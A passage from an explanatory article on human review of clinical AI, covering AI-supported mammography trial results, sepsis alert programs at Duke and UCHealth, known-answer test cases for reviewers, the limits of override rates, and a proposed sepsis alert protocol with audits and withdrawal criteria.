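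The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
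|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI also found a larger share of cancers, a statistically significant difference, and radiologists had much less reading to do.

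This design has the strongest evidence of any here, because the researchers assigned real patients at random and waited up to two years to find out what the screening had missed. Its weakness is that a cancer the software scores too low gets only one reader. In *Performance across different versions*, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found by screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. Because an update can change which women get a second reader, a hospital should check the scores again after each one.

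Other ways of dividing the work add work elsewhere. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when AI replaced one of the two radiologists in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, 38% more cases went to arbitration. It also describes an experiment in which radiologists gave the second opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from AI rather than a person. But overall accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%).

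### A team between the alert and the bedside

Sepsis alerts go to people who are already busy with other patients. Duke University Hospital and UCHealth, a hospital system based in Colorado, had trouble with alerts to bedside staff, and each then sent them to a separate group of nurses.

At Duke, overworked staff had learned to dismiss an older system's pop-up alerts. Its replacement, Sepsis Watch, used a model trained on 50,000 patient records and sent alerts to rapid-response nurses, who were supposed to phone an emergency doctor about every high-risk patient. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article, reports that doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, had no good answer because the software didn't give reasons. She and her colleagues began to read the patient's chart before they called, so they were reviewing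 alerts that the protocol had only required them to pass on.

Nobody had planned for the nurses' extra work, which included learning when to avoid approaching doctors and how to tell whether a doctor would be receptive to an alert. Elish, who studied the project at Duke's invitation, calls this "repair work" and thinks such projects fail when all the money goes to the technology. She also found that staff made up explanations for the alerts. One nurse wrongly believed that the software searched for keywords.

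UCHealth's initial three-month pilot brought no improvement, according to The Colorado Sun (2023). Nurses told managers they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick. Some wrote vital signs on their arms and typed them in at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of late alerts. UCHealth then moved the alerts to a center in an office building, where intensive care nurses each watch up to 500 patients.

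| | Duke | UCHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert | Rapid-response nurses | Intensive care nurses at a remote center |
| What they can check | The patient's chart | The chart, vital signs and a camera in the room |
| Whom they contact | An emergency doctor | Bedside staff or a rapid-response team |

UCHealth estimated in 2023 that its sepsis alerts saved 375 lives a year. UCHealth (2024) counted about 1,000 "saves" a year, up from about 200 when the program began. UCHealth (2025) estimated that it prevented at least 1,000 sepsis deaths a year, compared with hospitals that have average death rates. These are the hospital system's own figures, they don't all measure the same thing, and none of the accounts describes a control group. The comparison with average hospitals doesn't separate the program's effect from the effects of everything else UCHealth does well, or of any differences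 between its patients and other hospitals' patients.

According to UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU*, a patient whom the software flags and a nurse then selects has a better than even chance of deteriorating within 12 hours. In the largest study, 13% to 26% of alerts from Epic's second version were right. Deterioration is a broader category than sepsis, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a large improvement from nurse review is plausible if experienced nurses have time to read the charts.

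The main cost is staff. UCHealth monitors more than 2,000 patients a day, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UCHealth expands virtual sepsis monitoring*. If each nurse monitors 500 patients, that takes at least four nurses on duty day and night, or about 17 to 19 full-time jobs, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. Small hospitals would probably have to share a center.

A remote nurse also can't examine patients, so her call should prompt someone at the bedside to check the patient and should never be an order to treat. Even then, the calls take up time on the ward. Elven Mitchell's complaint about Kaiser concerned alerts from a central team like this one.

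### Test cases with known answers

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb, so nobody can judge how carefully they look by counting the bombs they find. X-ray machines at many airports therefore insert artificial images of weapons into pictures of real luggage. An officer who notices one presses a button, and the screen shows that it was a test. A message also appears if the officer misses one. These tests give managers a detection rate and officers regular practice with immediate feedback.

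A hospital could likewise test its review team by adding old cases with known outcomes to the queue, including some the software got wrong. It shouldn't send false alerts to the bedside, where they could lead to unnecessary treatment. The queue would have to remove each test case as soon as a reviewer responded, before anyone acted on it.

Suppose a reviewer catches 48 of 60 inserted errors. Her detection rate is 80%, and the 95% margin of error is:

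**1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.10**

Her true rate is therefore probably between 70% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish her from someone who approves everything unread, but too wide to show that she is better than a colleague who scored 75%. Halving the margin to 5 points would take about 246 test cases. A hospital would do better to combine results for the whole team than to rank individuals.

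The queue also needs cases in which the software was right. Otherwise, a reviewer could score 100% by rejecting everything.

The airport method measures how well people find artificial threats. Showing that they also find more real ones is much harder, because real threats are rare. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases, or pay more attention because they expect them, and either would inflate the detection rate. Test cases also take time from real work, and staff will resent them if managers use the results as a trap. The hospital should tell staff that the tests exist and use the scores for training.

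### What an override rate hides

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts overrides that correct an error separately from those that introduce one, whereas an override rate adds the two together. Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate | Overrides that were justified | Errors let through |
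|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaz | 80 | 20 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Evans | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% | 90 |
| Ford | 10 | 0 | 1% | 100% | 90 |

Diaz and Evans have the same override rate, but Evans could have got his by rejecting every tenth output without reading any. An audit of overrides would expose him. But Ford's mistakes are all among the outputs he agreed with, so the same audit would give him a perfect score even though he missed 90 errors. If auditors checked a random 100 of Ford's 990 agreements, they would expect to find about nine errors, compared with about two in a random 100 of Diaz's.

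Auditing the cases where a reviewer agreed with the software still can't show whether it changed her mind, because she may have already reached the same answer. That requires a record of her answer from before she saw the software's, which is another reason to have her decide first. Researchers can then measure how often people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it, as they did in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

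The auditors also have to check patients the software never flagged, because a missed case produces no alert for anyone to accept or reject.

### A revised sepsis protocol

The protocol below draws on these designs and on what went wrong in Adam Hart's and Melissa Beebe's cases. It has not been tested, and its time limits and thresholds are only illustrations.

1. **Within 5 minutes of the alert**, a nurse on a separate review team reads the patient's chart with the software's score hidden and records whether sepsis seems likely, unlikely or unclear. She then sees the score. She can close the alert if sepsis seems unlikely and the patient is stable. Otherwise, she calls the ward. If the patient's blood pressure is very low, the alert goes to the ward at once.
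2. **Within 15 minutes**, the bedside nurse examines the patient. She has to do this even if she doubts the alert.
3. **If she thinks a test or treatment is wrong for this patient**, she can pause it herself with one click and one sentence about what she found. She doesn't need permission. The review nurse and any doctor can also pause the protocol.
4. **Within 30 minutes**, a doctor or other prescriber gives a second opinion. The pause sends the request automatically, and if nobody answers within ten minutes, the system calls the rapid-response team. The prescriber then decides whether to treat the patient, end the protocol or check again at a fixed time.

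If the patient is in septic shock, this leaves half an hour to give antibiotics within the recommended hour. The prescriber can also record the reason that SEP-1 requires for giving less fluid.

Green lists supervisor approval for overrides among the measures researchers should test. Here the nurse's decision takes effect immediately, and a doctor comes to give a second opinion. If the nurse thinks the patient is only dehydrated, she can pause the antibiotics and continue caring for him until the doctor arrives.

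The system stores the time of each step, the review nurse's first judgment, the bedside nurse's findings and the final decision. Staff write one sentence explaining why they followed or rejected the alert. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that high-stakes systems ask for reasons in the person's own words, which makes it harder to approve an output without thinking.

Each month, nurses and doctors from other wards audit random samples of alerts that staff followed, alerts that staff rejected, alerts that the review team closed, and patients who had no alert. They see what staff knew at the time and write down their own judgment before they learn what the nurse did or what happened to the patient. This makes them less likely to condemn a reasonable decision just because it turned out badly.

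An override counts as made in good faith if the nurse examined the patient, recorded a clinical reason and asked for the second opinion. The hospital promises in writing not to discipline her for it, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis. It can still act against someone who skips the examination or falsifies the record. If the auditors find a pattern of dangerous decisions, they offer training first. Ward managers see figures for the whole ward but never an individual's override rate.

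**Withdrawal.** Before the launch, the hospital names a safety officer who must switch the alerts off if any of these things happens:

- The positive predictive value falls from 20% at launch to below 12% for two months in a row.
- The review team catches fewer than 70% of the inserted errors over three months.
- More than one in ten second opinions arrive late.
- The developer updates the model, or the hospital changes the threshold, without a new silent test.
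- A patient comes to serious harm and the alert or the protocol may have contributed.

With 200 alerts a month, a positive predictive value of 20% has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so two months below 12% would be very unlikely by chance. Any staff member can ask the safety officer to suspend the alerts, and the officer must answer the same day. While the alerts are off, nurses screen patients with a simple score like the one in the Saudi trial.

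The second opinion is likely to be the hardest part to deliver, especially at night. If a hospital can't get a prescriber to a patient in time, pausing treatment becomes dangerous for patients who do have sepsis, and nurses will learn not to pause. The review team could also close a correct alert, so the auditors would have to watch closely for this. A hospital could test the protocol by introducing it on its wards in a random order and comparing deaths, the time to antibiotics and the number of patients who got treatment they didn't need.
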